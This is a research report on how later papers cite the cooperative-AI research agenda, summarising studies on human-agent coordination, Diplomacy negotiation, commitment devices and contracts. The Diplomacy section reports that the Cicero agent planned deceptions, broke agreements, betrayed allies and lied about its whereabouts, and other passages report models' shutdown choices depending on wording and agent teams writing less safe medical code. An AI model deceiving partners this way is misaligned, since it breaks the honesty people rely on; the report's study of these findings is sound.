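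The introduction to *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) cites the agenda at the phrase "cooperative behavior", alongside only a survey of communication among agents that three of the same researchers co-wrote. Yang and colleagues then define cooperation themselves rather than borrowing a definition. They treat it as the process by which agents communicate, plan, revise and act to satisfy a task's constraints together. The four types of constraint concern location, timing, the participants and their abilities, and prerequisites such as tools. These types do not correspond to the agenda's four clusters.

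Yang and colleagues found that teams of three GPT-5.4 agents averaged 809 points in a resource-gathering game when they could not exchange messages. The teams averaged 267 under a central coordinator and 182 when the agents spoke in turn before acting, partly because talking used up the limited time. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting and the silent teams' scores had a standard deviation of 406. Weaker models sometimes benefited from a coordinator. The result is relevant to the agenda's communication problems, but Yang and colleagues do not link it to any of them when they cite the agenda.

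Other papers cite the agenda to show what falls outside their own subject. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) places it in "a separate line of work" on cooperation in game theory and reinforcement learning, along with the *Nature* comment, a survey by Du and colleagues, and a paper by Christoffersen and colleagues. This description is narrower than the agenda, which also covers language processing and building social platforms.

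Srinivasan and colleagues studied why a team of well-behaved models can make less safe choices than one of those models alone. In one task, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for one written by a single agent. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with giving one agent authority to change any file. A role with such powers is an institution in the agenda's sense, but Srinivasan and colleagues took their main explanation, the diffusion of responsibility, from social psychology and the study of organisations.

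*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) comes closer to engaging with the agenda. Its introduction cites the agenda as one of four examples of a "mechanism design" viewpoint, meaning research on how to design institutions or models that lead to desirable cooperation. That description fits most of the agenda, although Dafoe and colleagues also counted research that gives insight into cooperation among the field's central goals. Perrault and Wilder argue that researchers also need to work backwards, from observed cooperation to its causes. The citation is still general motivation, because they are drawing a contrast with a whole body of work and could drop any one example without changing the argument.

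Perrault and Wilder had three models choose how to divide credits and tasks with another model. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits for the other model when the prompt described that model as its "continuation". It almost never did so when the prompt used the word "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. When told that future partners would see its decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits. Reputation is one of the problems the agenda lists, but Perrault and Wilder compare this last result with a 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues rather than with the agenda.

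*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) cites the agenda more times than any other paper. They compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game in which players pick apples from six trees. The apples grow back, but a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. One computer-controlled player harvested recklessly throughout, and the experimenters removed apples at random up to three times per game. The human groups preserved the trees better than the agents did, and being able to exchange messages helped the agents more than it helped the people.

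The opening sentence cites the agenda with two other works for the claim that disturbances threaten collective outcomes. Two later passages each cite it with three other works for the claim that communication is important. The agenda is weak support for this second claim because it reviews other people's research and reports no experiments on communication. A meta-analysis of human social dilemmas, cited in one of those two passages, is much better evidence.

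Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues cite only the agenda when they discuss what the players talked about. Each message belonged to one of six types, and both people and agents rarely used the types for proposing a joint strategy, reaching an agreement or discussing one. The researchers relate this to the agenda, which they cite for the point that shared plans, joint commitments and cooperative norms are still open problems for artificial agents. The citation is classed here as general motivation, the weaker class, because it helps to interpret a finding and the paper's question about resilience comes from the group's own earlier work. It also doesn't refer to a particular request in the agenda, such as the one for languages in which agents can write commitment contracts. It could still be classed as a named problem, since commitments and norms are among the agenda's subjects.

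The apple game in this study goes back to a 2017 paper that Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, two of the agenda's co-authors, wrote with several colleagues. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues would have needed a different experiment without that paper, but they could have replaced the agenda with a few other references.

### A thesis that cites the agenda for a name

Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Master of Philosophy thesis at University College London, cites the agenda once, as the source of the field's name. The citation is in the sixth of seven chapters, and the agenda is the last of the thesis's 82 references, which are numbered in order of appearance.

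Those chapters contain the main experiments, in which a planning agent watches the players of a game and gives them extra rewards and penalties. The planner predicts how each player will adjust its strategy in the next learning step, and chooses incentives that steer the adjustment towards a higher total reward. In simple games, the players learned to cooperate where they would probably have learned to defect without the planner. Cooperation in some of the games lasted after Baumann switched the planner off, but others needed continued intervention. Results in more complex games were mixed. This work would easily fit the agenda's call for mechanism design beyond auctions, but Baumann does not cite the agenda for that problem.

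Baumann cites the agenda only once in chapter six, but draws on it more than that. The chapter's list of aspects of the goal of multi-agent learning, which begins with "the strategic context, the extent of common versus conflicting interest", appears word for word in the abstract of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Baumann's definition of cooperative AI also starts with the agenda's phrasing, but narrows the subject from the joint welfare of people and machines to artificial learners in social dilemmas. A sentence about the need to re-conceive artificial intelligence as cooperative is closer to the *Nature* comment, which is not in the bibliography.

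The only citation still counts as general motivation, since it credits the agenda for a name. The surrounding text also borrows a concept without citing it, so a reader who looked only at citing sentences would underestimate the agenda's influence on this chapter. Baumann's thesis shares no author with the agenda, but Graepel, who co-wrote the agenda, was one of Baumann's two supervisors. The thesis is therefore poor evidence that the agenda reached people outside its authors' circle.

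### The nine citations compared

| Work | Place | Cited with | What the citation supports | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann | Chapter 6 | Nothing else | The name "Cooperative AI" | General motivation |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Introduction, first sentence | Two other works | Disturbances threaten collective outcomes | General motivation |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Introduction | Three other works | Communication helps groups to coordinate | General motivation |
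| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Background on resilience | Three other works | Communication helps groups to recover | General motivation |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Analysis of messages | Nothing else | Plans, commitments and norms remain open problems | General motivation, close to named problem |
| Kumar and colleagues | Related work | Three other works, including the *Nature* comment | Teams of models face social dilemmas | General motivation |
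| Srinivasan and colleagues | Related work | Three other works, including the *Nature* comment | A separate line of work exists | General motivation |
| Perrault and Wilder | Introduction | Three other works | Existing research concentrates on design | General motivation |
| Yang and colleagues | Introduction | One other work | Results depend on cooperative behaviour | General motivation |

All nine citations in this hand-picked sample fall in the weakest class. The classes apply only to the passages in the table, so a further mention elsewhere in a paper, such as in an appendix, could raise its class.

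### Surveys

A survey may make substantive use of the agenda even if it cites it only routinely in the introduction. If a survey sorted the literature under the agenda's headings of understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, for example, the agenda would have determined its structure. A division into games of common interest and games of mixed motives would be much weaker evidence of the agenda's influence, because game theorists made that distinction long before 2020.

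The sample contains no surveys, so it does not show whether surveys have adopted the four clusters. Srinivasan and colleagues list Du and colleagues' *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) alongside the agenda, but this shows only that they place both works in the same area, not how Du and colleagues used the agenda.

Of the six works, Baumann's sixth chapter comes closest to a survey. It lists three of the agenda's clusters, understanding, communication and commitments, as skills that cooperation requires. It then discusses skills under different headings: reasoning about other agents, a robust motivation to cooperate, and partial cooperation where full cooperation is out of reach.

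### Influence that an opening citation can hide

Classifying citations this way may understate the agenda's influence on researchers' choice of topic. Someone could read it, decide to study cooperation, spend two years on an experiment and then cite it only in the first sentence of the paper. That paper might not exist without the agenda, even though deleting the citation would barely change the text.

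For this reason, a citation that serves as general motivation does not prove that the agenda had no effect. It does not show an effect either, because an author who had chosen the topic years earlier and looked for a reference shortly before the deadline could have written the same opening sentence.

Authors' own accounts could distinguish the two cases. One example, which a citation count would miss, is a reader's web note from March 2021, also titled *Cooperative AI*. The reader writes that the agenda gave a name to ideas and interests "I've had for a while now", which connected multi-agent learning, value alignment, safety and social good. The reader also hopes that AI could help with global deadlocks through the design of institutions. This is direct testimony of influence, although the reader already had the interests that the agenda brought together.

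Statements in the papers can give similar hints. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues describe the lack of a benchmark for comparing people and language-model agents as a gap in "Cooperative AI", and Baumann calls the thesis a modest contribution to the nascent field. These authors placed their work in the field that the agenda named, but by 2025 a researcher could have picked up the name from the *Nature* comment, a workshop or a colleague without reading the agenda. In Baumann's case, it is hard to separate the agenda's influence from the supervisor's.

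Dated records would be more convincing. A project proposal written before the experiments began would show that one of the agenda's problems had shaped the plan if it discussed that problem. A researcher's list of publications could show a change of subject after December 2020, though the growth of language models in the same years could also explain many such changes. Interviewers could ask citing authors what they were working on before they read the agenda and which decisions they made differently afterwards. People often misremember why they chose a topic, so their answers would be more credible if early drafts, emails or grant applications supported them.

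## Papers on understanding and communication that cite the agenda

The agenda's first two clusters cover predicting a partner and exchanging information with one, so papers on these subjects have more reason than most to cite a particular problem from it. The sample here is small and hand-picked. It adds two citing papers to the six works already described. Both are from DeepMind in 2021 and share authors with the agenda. Several other papers are included below because they continue the same research or study honesty in negotiation. They do not count as citing papers, and no conclusion depends on whether they cite the agenda.

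*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) and *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) do not cite the agenda, although both study how language-model agents communicate with their partners. The sample's only citations from 2025 and 2026 are therefore those in the language-model papers already described.

### Understanding: cooperation with unfamiliar partners

An agent that learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself tends to learn habits that only its copies share. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Copies of one agent settle on a side during training and then collide with a newcomer who prefers the other. The agenda discusses such conventions in its pages on understanding behaviour. It also warns that cooperation between machines can depend on a narrow range of strategies.

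Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to train agents to work with unfamiliar people without recording any human play. They used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish. Both cooks get the same reward for each delivery, so their interests are identical.

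Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents each learn the game with copies of themselves, starting from different random settings. The researchers save three versions of each agent, from before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. The resulting 96 partners have different conventions and levels of skill. In the second stage, a new agent learns to score as highly as possible with these partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

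The new agent performed much better when its training pool included less skilled partners. Paired with a program that imitated human players, it completed an average of 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent whose pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks made up part of the loss when the pool lacked less skilled partners, but brought no improvement when it included them.

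Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from the different training methods and regularly said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest on average, and participants preferred that agent to all three established alternatives, including one trained with a model of human play, previously the best method. The new agent also spent more time moving than the others, which suggests it got stuck behind its partner less often. All this evidence comes from one game with a fixed reward, so it does not show that the method would work in other tasks.

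The paper cites the agenda three times. In its opening sentence, it calls collaboration with new partners a longstanding challenge and cites four works, including the agenda and one from 2004. It later recommends the agenda, in an aside, as a broader review of cooperative AI. These two citations serve as general motivation.

The third citation is more specific. The agenda is the only source cited for the statement that researchers have seldom tested high-performing agents with humans, particularly outside competitive games. The paper's human experiment helps to fill this gap, so the citation comes close to a named problem. However, the sentence reports a shortage of studies and does not mention any question that the agenda poses. Without the agenda, the authors would have needed another source for this one remark, but the experiment would have been the same. The citation therefore belongs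 in the weaker class, general motivation.

These citations are even weaker evidence of influence because the agenda and the Overcooked paper share two authors, Kevin McKee and Edward Hughes. Thore Graepel, another of the agenda's authors, commented on a draft of the Overcooked paper.

The second citing paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), presents a suite of 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 tests based on them. Agents can practise in a game without limit, but in the test they face a "background population" of other agents they have never met.

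The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. In some tests they are in the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In others they are visitors and have to recognise and follow the conventions of the group they join. A third kind of test fills every position with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. Except in the purely competitive games, they also trained a "prosocial" version of each by sharing rewards among the players. The prosocial agents generally did worse in the tests. In a version of the Stag Hunt, for example, they had practised only with other cooperators, and defectors could easily exploit them. But in Clean Up, where someone has to stop picking berries to clean a polluted river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

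None of the agents learned to play the suite's two cooking games, which were inspired by earlier work on an Overcooked-like game. Strouse and colleagues succeeded at a similar cooking game that same year using one of the same algorithms, so the failure probably had more to do with the set-up than the type of game.

The agenda comes up once in the main text, in a passage on additional measures. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking how the tested agents affect the background players, and whether any benefit or harm is shared fairly. For *m* background players with rewards *r*, none of them negative, their measure of equality is

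1 - Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ - *r*ⱼ| / (2*m* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ)

The equality measure equals 1 if everyone earns the same. If two players earn 3 and 1, it is 1 - 4/16, or 0.75. Leibo and colleagues write that this could "perhaps" connect with research agendas on beneficial and cooperative AI, and they cite a 2015 agenda by Russell and colleagues and the 2020 agenda.

This citation is also general motivation, because the measure comes from a 2017 paper by Perolat and colleagues rather than from the agenda. In the appendix that reports results for this measure, the prosocial agents usually raised the background players' average reward without making their rewards less equal. The exception was the game of Chicken, where the average rose sharply and inequality rose slightly.

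Melting Pot has a closer connection to the agenda that the paper does not mention. The agenda's introduction calls for training environments in which cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". The suite meets much of this request, but Leibo and colleagues justify it by the lack of an accepted benchmark for multi-agent learning and by the example of ImageNet. Joel Leibo and Graepel co-wrote both documents, so both may reflect plans they already had. The request is outside the four clusters, so a count by cluster would miss it.

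| Work | Place | Cited with | What the citation supports | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Introduction, first sentence | Three other works | Collaboration with new partners is a longstanding challenge | General motivation |
| Strouse and colleagues | Related work, on diversity | Nothing else | Few studies test strong agents with humans | General motivation, close to named problem |
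| Strouse and colleagues | Related work, on human-agent interaction | Nothing else | A broader review of the field exists | General motivation |
| Leibo and colleagues | Additional measures | One other agenda | A fairness measure may interest other researchers | General motivation |

### The Overcooked studies as a sustained line

The Overcooked research is the best candidate for a sustained line of work on understanding. It began when Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the kitchen game as a test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They found that agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves and drastically worse with a program that stood in for a human. To fix this, they recorded people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and trained an agent to work with that program. Strouse and colleagues adopted the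 game, aimed to outperform this method, and called the 2019 study a key predecessor.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) identifies a weakness in Fictitious Co-Play. In its example, a kitchen can make onion soup more quickly than tomato soup. Agents that train for the highest score all learn to make onion soup, so the pool of training partners contains none that prefers tomato soup. When a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool spoils it. The paper proposes adding partners whose preferences lower the score.

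Strouse and colleagues had anticipated this limit, warning that their method could produce poor partners if people approached a task in ways the reward function did not reflect. They had also suggested combining varied partners with data from human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explores that combination. The researchers train a model to generate simulated partners, adjust it with limited human data, and have people play with agents trained with nine different methods.

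The series passes the four tests of a sustained line of research. Each later study uses the game, and the 2023 and 2024 studies also build on Fictitious Co-Play or compare other methods with it. The 2019 and 2021 teams share no authors, which meets the requirement for outsiders. The work spans five years. The question has also become more precise: in 2019 it was whether agents need human data to work well with people, and by 2023 it was which differences between people the training partners must represent.

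This progress matches part of the agenda. Dafoe and colleagues wrote that agents often need to understand the causes of others' behaviour, including their preferences, because behaviour alone reveals too little. The tomato example is a simple case of that problem. But the research began before the agenda. Carroll and colleagues' study appeared fourteen months earlier, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites it and describes interest in games such as Overcooked and Hanabi, a cooperative card game, as already growing. Strouse and colleagues cite the agenda three times, which places their work in the field it named but does not show that they took their question from it.

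No later paper in the sample clearly tests its agents on Melting Pot, though the suite could be the start of another line of work, since researchers build benchmarks for others to use. The apple game in the earlier study of people and GPT-4 agents resembles Melting Pot's Commons Harvest games, but both come from a 2017 paper by Perolat and colleagues.

### Communication: negotiation and honesty

Melting Pot does not test communication. In a footnote, Leibo and colleagues call communication and language the largest category of existing research they left out, and say others could add it later. Of the works sampled so far, only the study of the apple game cites the agenda for a claim about communication itself.

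Strouse and colleagues' paper could be counted under communication instead of understanding, because the agenda lists Overcooked, Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy (the board game played without talking) as places to study common ground, the shared background that lets one party interpret another. Players in these games convey information through their moves. For example, a cook who waits beside a pot with an empty dish shows that they intend to serve the soup. Moving the paper would give communication one more citing paper and understanding one fewer. Strouse and colleagues don't mention a cluster when they cite the agenda, so their citations don't show which placement is right.

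In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Only one player can win outright, but players need allies to make much progress, and an ally can gain a great deal by lying about their next move. This makes the game a good test of the agenda's question about honest communication under mixed motives.

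In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy agents ways to negotiate and agree on joint plans. These agents outperformed others that could not negotiate, but groups of them were vulnerable to a member who broke agreements. The advantage of breaking an agreement fell sharply when the other agents were inclined to punish it. The plans took the form of contracts, so the study is also relevant to commitment.

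The Diplomacy paper is not one of the sample's citing papers, but it has clear links to the agenda. McKee, Graepel and Yoram Bachrach co-wrote both. The paper's abstract opens with the statement that the success of human civilisation "is rooted in our ability to cooperate", and the agenda's abstract uses the same words about the success of the human species. Because the two works share three authors, the common wording shows only continuity within one group of researchers.

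Research on the game Diplomacy is the strongest candidate for a sustained line of research on communication, but it began long before the agenda. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), published six months before the agenda, lists an automated player from 1989 and 1995 work on a negotiating agent. The agenda also cites the 1995 work when it mentions Diplomacy.

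In 2022, Meta introduced two agents that advanced research on the game Diplomacy. Diplodocus played without talking, while Cicero negotiated in ordinary language and played at a level competitive with humans. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of Austria's home centres early on. Human players would often take this as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. The move's usual meaning among people did not fit the agent's strategy, which shows why common ground matters even without words, though this is one person's account of one game.

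Cicero's developers said that they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, reports from game transcripts that Cicero planned deceptions in advance, broke agreements and betrayed allies who were no longer useful. When a player asked where it had been, it gave a false answer that implied it had a girlfriend. The agenda had suggested that society might expect machines to declare that they are machines and to avoid deception, and Cicero did neither in this exchange. The examples show that training for honesty did not prevent deception, but they are selected messages and cannot show how common it was.

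More recent studies examine the negotiations more closely. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) is about detecting deceptive proposals. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify messages from people and language models, compares their tactics, and relates those tactics to success in the game. It was partly a response to earlier work with language models that focused on who won.

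This research as a whole passes the four tests. Researchers have used the same game for more than thirty years, and the survey relied on transcripts from another group's experiment. The question has also advanced from whether a program can play and negotiate to when it deceives and whether others can tell. There is less evidence that others have built on Kramár and colleagues' own result. *Should I Trust You?* mentions their study in a list of research on deception in games, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an assessment of Cicero's play, lists it in its references. Neither mention shows that later researchers used the negotiation methods or tested the finding about punishment. By contrast, later studies tried to improve the Fictitious Co-Play method.

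The agenda did not originate this line of research either. Its question about honesty closely fits the recent Diplomacy research, but programmers had been working on the game for three decades, and lying is so important in it that anyone who built a negotiating agent would have faced the same question.

### Problems without a citing paper

Neither of the two 2021 papers addresses the agenda's questions about preferences. Strouse and colleagues say their agents learn to collaborate on one task and do not infer human preferences in general. No citing paper in the sample covers people who misstate what they want, AI advisers that help people foresee the consequences of their actions, or how groups first reach a cooperative equilibrium.

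More problems are missing under communication:

- Machines that teach people.
- Languages that agents invent for themselves and humans can understand.
- Latency, the delay between sending a message and receiving it. The agenda's example is a rover on Mars, which has to act partly on its own because a signal from Earth takes between 3 and 23 minutes to arrive.
- Equilibria that depend on a shared signal.
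- Cryptographic methods for sharing private data.

Some of these gaps may be due to the agenda's wording. It describes why latency matters for cooperation but contains no definite question about it. Others may reflect citation habits in neighbouring fields. Someone who builds a chess program that explains its moves could reasonably cite interpretability research and never come across the agenda.

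This report has described only eight citing works so far, most of them about agents that play games, so the gaps are also only weak evidence that nobody has cited the agenda for these problems.

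## Papers on commitment that cite the agenda

All thirteen citations described so far serve as general motivation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) is the first paper in the sample to present its method as a response to an open problem from the agenda. It is the only citing paper this section adds, and it brings the small, hand-picked sample to nine works. Two other studies discussed below, on contracts that transfer rewards between agents, do not cite the agenda, but they are needed to judge whether research on contracts forms a sustained line and where it draws on the agenda.

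### A procedure for voluntary commitment

Game theorists had already proposed several kinds of binding promise. In Renou's 2009 model, each player can rule out some of its own actions before the game. Such unconditional promises do not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that conditional promises can. However, each promise may depend on the other player's, which may depend on the first, and so on without end. Conditional promises also require the players to reveal their strategies to each other.

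Zhu and colleagues replace these nested conditions with a procedure that the agents repeat at every step of a game:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects them as a whole.
3. If everyone accepts, all the agents carry out their proposals. If anyone rejects, each agent chooses its action freely.

Each agent *i* proposes an action *m*ᵢ and sets *c*ᵢ to 1 to accept the plan or 0 to reject it. If every *c*ᵢ is 1, each agent's action *a*ᵢ equals *m*ᵢ. Otherwise, each agent picks *a*ᵢ using a separate policy. The game's environment is the commitment device because it holds agents to any plan they have all accepted.

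Zhu and colleagues prove that this procedure makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players have the agenda's payoffs, which are in the same order as theirs, and both propose C, accept only if the other has also proposed C, and defect if there is no agreement. Each then gets 1. If one player instead proposes D, or proposes C and then rejects the plan, there is no agreement, so the other defects and the first player gets at most 0. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the procedure does not guarantee cooperation.

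A method called differentiable commitment learning trains agents to use this procedure. Each agent learns what to propose, when to accept, and how to act without an agreement. When it adjusts its proposals, it accounts for how the change would affect the other agents' willingness to accept. One version calculates this effect from the other agents' actual policies, and a decentralised version uses estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

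In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions learned to cooperate, while agents trained independently learned to defect. In a second game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares. For each square an agent had advanced, it gained 1 point per step and the other agent lost 2. Only agents trained with the new method learned to hold back.

Zhu and colleagues call their third game "purely conflicting". If the players choose different actions, one gains 2 and the other loses 1. Otherwise both get 0, so no agreement about a single step benefits both players. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which earned each an average of half a point per step. Despite its name, the repeated game therefore has mixed motives in the agenda's sense.

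The paper also tests the method with up to ten agents in a public goods game, where everyone gains if all contribute but each agent does better by keeping its own contribution. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals at every group size. Two agents earned a total of 0.997 and ten earned 3.66. If the game splits the pool equally and each agent can give at most 1, as the two-agent result suggests, the highest possible totals are 1 and 5. The ten agents would then have captured only about 73% of the possible gain, despite accepting almost every proposal.

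### The paper's four citations of the agenda

| Place | Cited with | What the citation supports | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, first sentence | Nothing else | The term "mixed-motive" | Borrowed concept |
| Introduction, second paragraph | Kalai and colleagues | Conditional commitments help in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Borrowed concept |
| Conclusion | Nothing else | The framework responds to an open problem on commitment | Named problem |
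| Appendix on related work | Fearon and Powell | Cooperation fails for two kinds of reason | Borrowed concept |

The strongest citation is in the conclusion, where Zhu and colleagues write that their framework "responds to the open problem in cooperative AI" on commitment capabilities, without relying on altruism. "Named problem" fits this use better than "general motivation". The conclusion names the subject of a whole cluster rather than one of the agenda's specific requests, but the introduction discusses conditional commitment and explains why existing devices fall short, and the method addresses two of the agenda's requests, for algorithms that choose commitments and for predictions of others' responses. It is not a substantive use, because the procedure and its proof would be the same without the agenda.

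Such a link is easy to add to a conclusion after the work is done, so the citation does not show that the agenda prompted the project. The introduction gives a different reason for the project, which is that earlier devices follow fixed rules designed for simple games and cannot adapt to more complex ones.

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues use the agenda's example of conditional commitment and write that such devices "have been verified" to help. Kalai and colleagues proved this in a theorem, but the agenda only works through an example, so "verified" is too strong for it. Zhu and colleagues took the idea mainly from another source.

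The paper and the agenda share no authors, so the paper is better evidence of outside influence than the 2021 DeepMind papers. However, Zhu and Pascal Poupart work at the University of Waterloo, where Kate Larson, who co-wrote the agenda, is a professor.

### A distinction from political science

The appendix cites the agenda for the claim that cooperation between self-interested agents fails because of either information problems or commitment problems. Agents have an information problem when they know too little or believe something false. In a commitment problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can't trust each other's promises, even though they may know everything relevant.

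Dafoe and colleagues took this distinction from political science. In 1995 James Fearon used it to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Each state has reason to misrepresent its own strength and resolve, so the other may misjudge them, or the states may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement. Robert Powell developed the second explanation in 2006. Zhu and colleagues cite both articles alongside the agenda, so the claim would still have sources without it.

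The agenda may still have introduced machine-learning researchers to the distinction. It called for more contact between AI research and the social sciences, and articles on the causes of war are unusual references for a paper about training algorithms. However, the citation does not show whether Zhu and colleagues found Fearon and Powell through the agenda or already knew their work.

The appendix also uses Fearon's distinction to organise earlier research. It lists communication and reasoning about opponents as remedies for information problems, and commitment devices as the remedy for commitment problems. These three remedies match the agenda's first three clusters, but the arrangement could have come from Fearon's distinction alone.

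### Formal contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gave learning agents a different commitment device, contracts that change their rewards. The paper does not cite the agenda. It responds to a March 2020 study by Edward Hughes and colleagues, in which agents could bind themselves to particular actions. Hughes, Joel Leibo and Yoram Bachrach co-wrote both that study and the agenda.

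Christoffersen and colleagues argue that letting agents bind themselves to actions is not enough in games such as Clean Up, where someone must clean a river before food will grow. Cleaning earns nothing, so no self-interested agent would promise to do it. A contract can solve this by having the agents who eat the food pay the one who cleans.

Formally, a contract is a function θ that assigns each agent a payment, positive or negative, for every state of the game and combination of actions. The payments sum to zero. The contract can also include a payment on signing. One agent proposes the contract, and any other agent can veto it. Once it is in force, agents can still choose any action, but agent *i* receives its ordinary reward plus θᵢ.

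The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player an amount *t*. With the agenda's payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | -0.5 + *t*, 1.5 - *t* |
| Row plays D | 1.5 - *t*, -0.5 + *t* | 0, 0 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. If *t* is greater than 0.5, cooperation is better for each player whatever the other does. A fine for defection would also need to exceed 0.5, but here the money goes to the other player. Both players prefer this contract to none because each gets 1 with it and 0 without it.

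The main theorem covers games in which every agent can observe the full state. If the range of permitted contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's strategy remains its best choice from every point in the game, which rules out threats the agent would not carry out.

In the proof, the other agents will veto any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can earn at most the highest total reward minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can earn that amount by proposing a contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint plan and charges the others a fee to sign.

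The proposer can therefore take the whole gain. In the table above, it could charge the other player a fee of 1 for signing, leaving itself with 2 and the other player with 0. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair in many settings. They also show that the theorem can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts, so trying to fix the unfairness by sharing the right to propose could lower the total payoff.

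The agenda suggested that contracts requiring everyone's consent might favour cooperation over coercion. The theorem partly supports this. The power to veto a contract protects agents from ending up worse off than they would be without one, but it does not give them a share of the benefit.

Christoffersen and colleagues developed a training method called MOCA, in which agents first learn how to behave under randomly chosen contracts and then learn which contracts to propose and accept. The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always matched or exceeded the total reward of a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game with enough food that there was little conflict. In a simpler public goods game, the single controller did better.

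The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed in Clean Up. The researchers described this dependence on hand-designed contracts as an obstacle to using the method in more realistic settings.

### Later uses of the contract model

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with others, including MOCA, for which they ran the published code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, MOCA failed to find a contract that all agents would accept, and the agents defected. Christoffersen and colleagues had found that contracts produced full cooperation in a game that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. The two results are therefore compatible, and together suggest that MOCA depends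 heavily on a human designer's choice of contracts.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2021 *Nature* comment and not the agenda, used language-model agents to compare contracts with repeated play, reputation, and a mediator to whom players can delegate their decisions. The six models, from 2024 and 2025, played four social dilemmas in all combinations and were told to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

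| Arrangement | Average score | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common in the population. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had occasionally defected under contracts and not consistently delegated to the mediator, so their shrinking share of the population helps explain the higher scores.

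Contracts in this study are payments between players that depend on their actions and sum to zero, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' definition. The main difference is that language models write them. Each model proposes a contract, the players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative for each player, whatever the others did. In a game about trust, the success rate was lower, at 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 50% and 67% for every other model.

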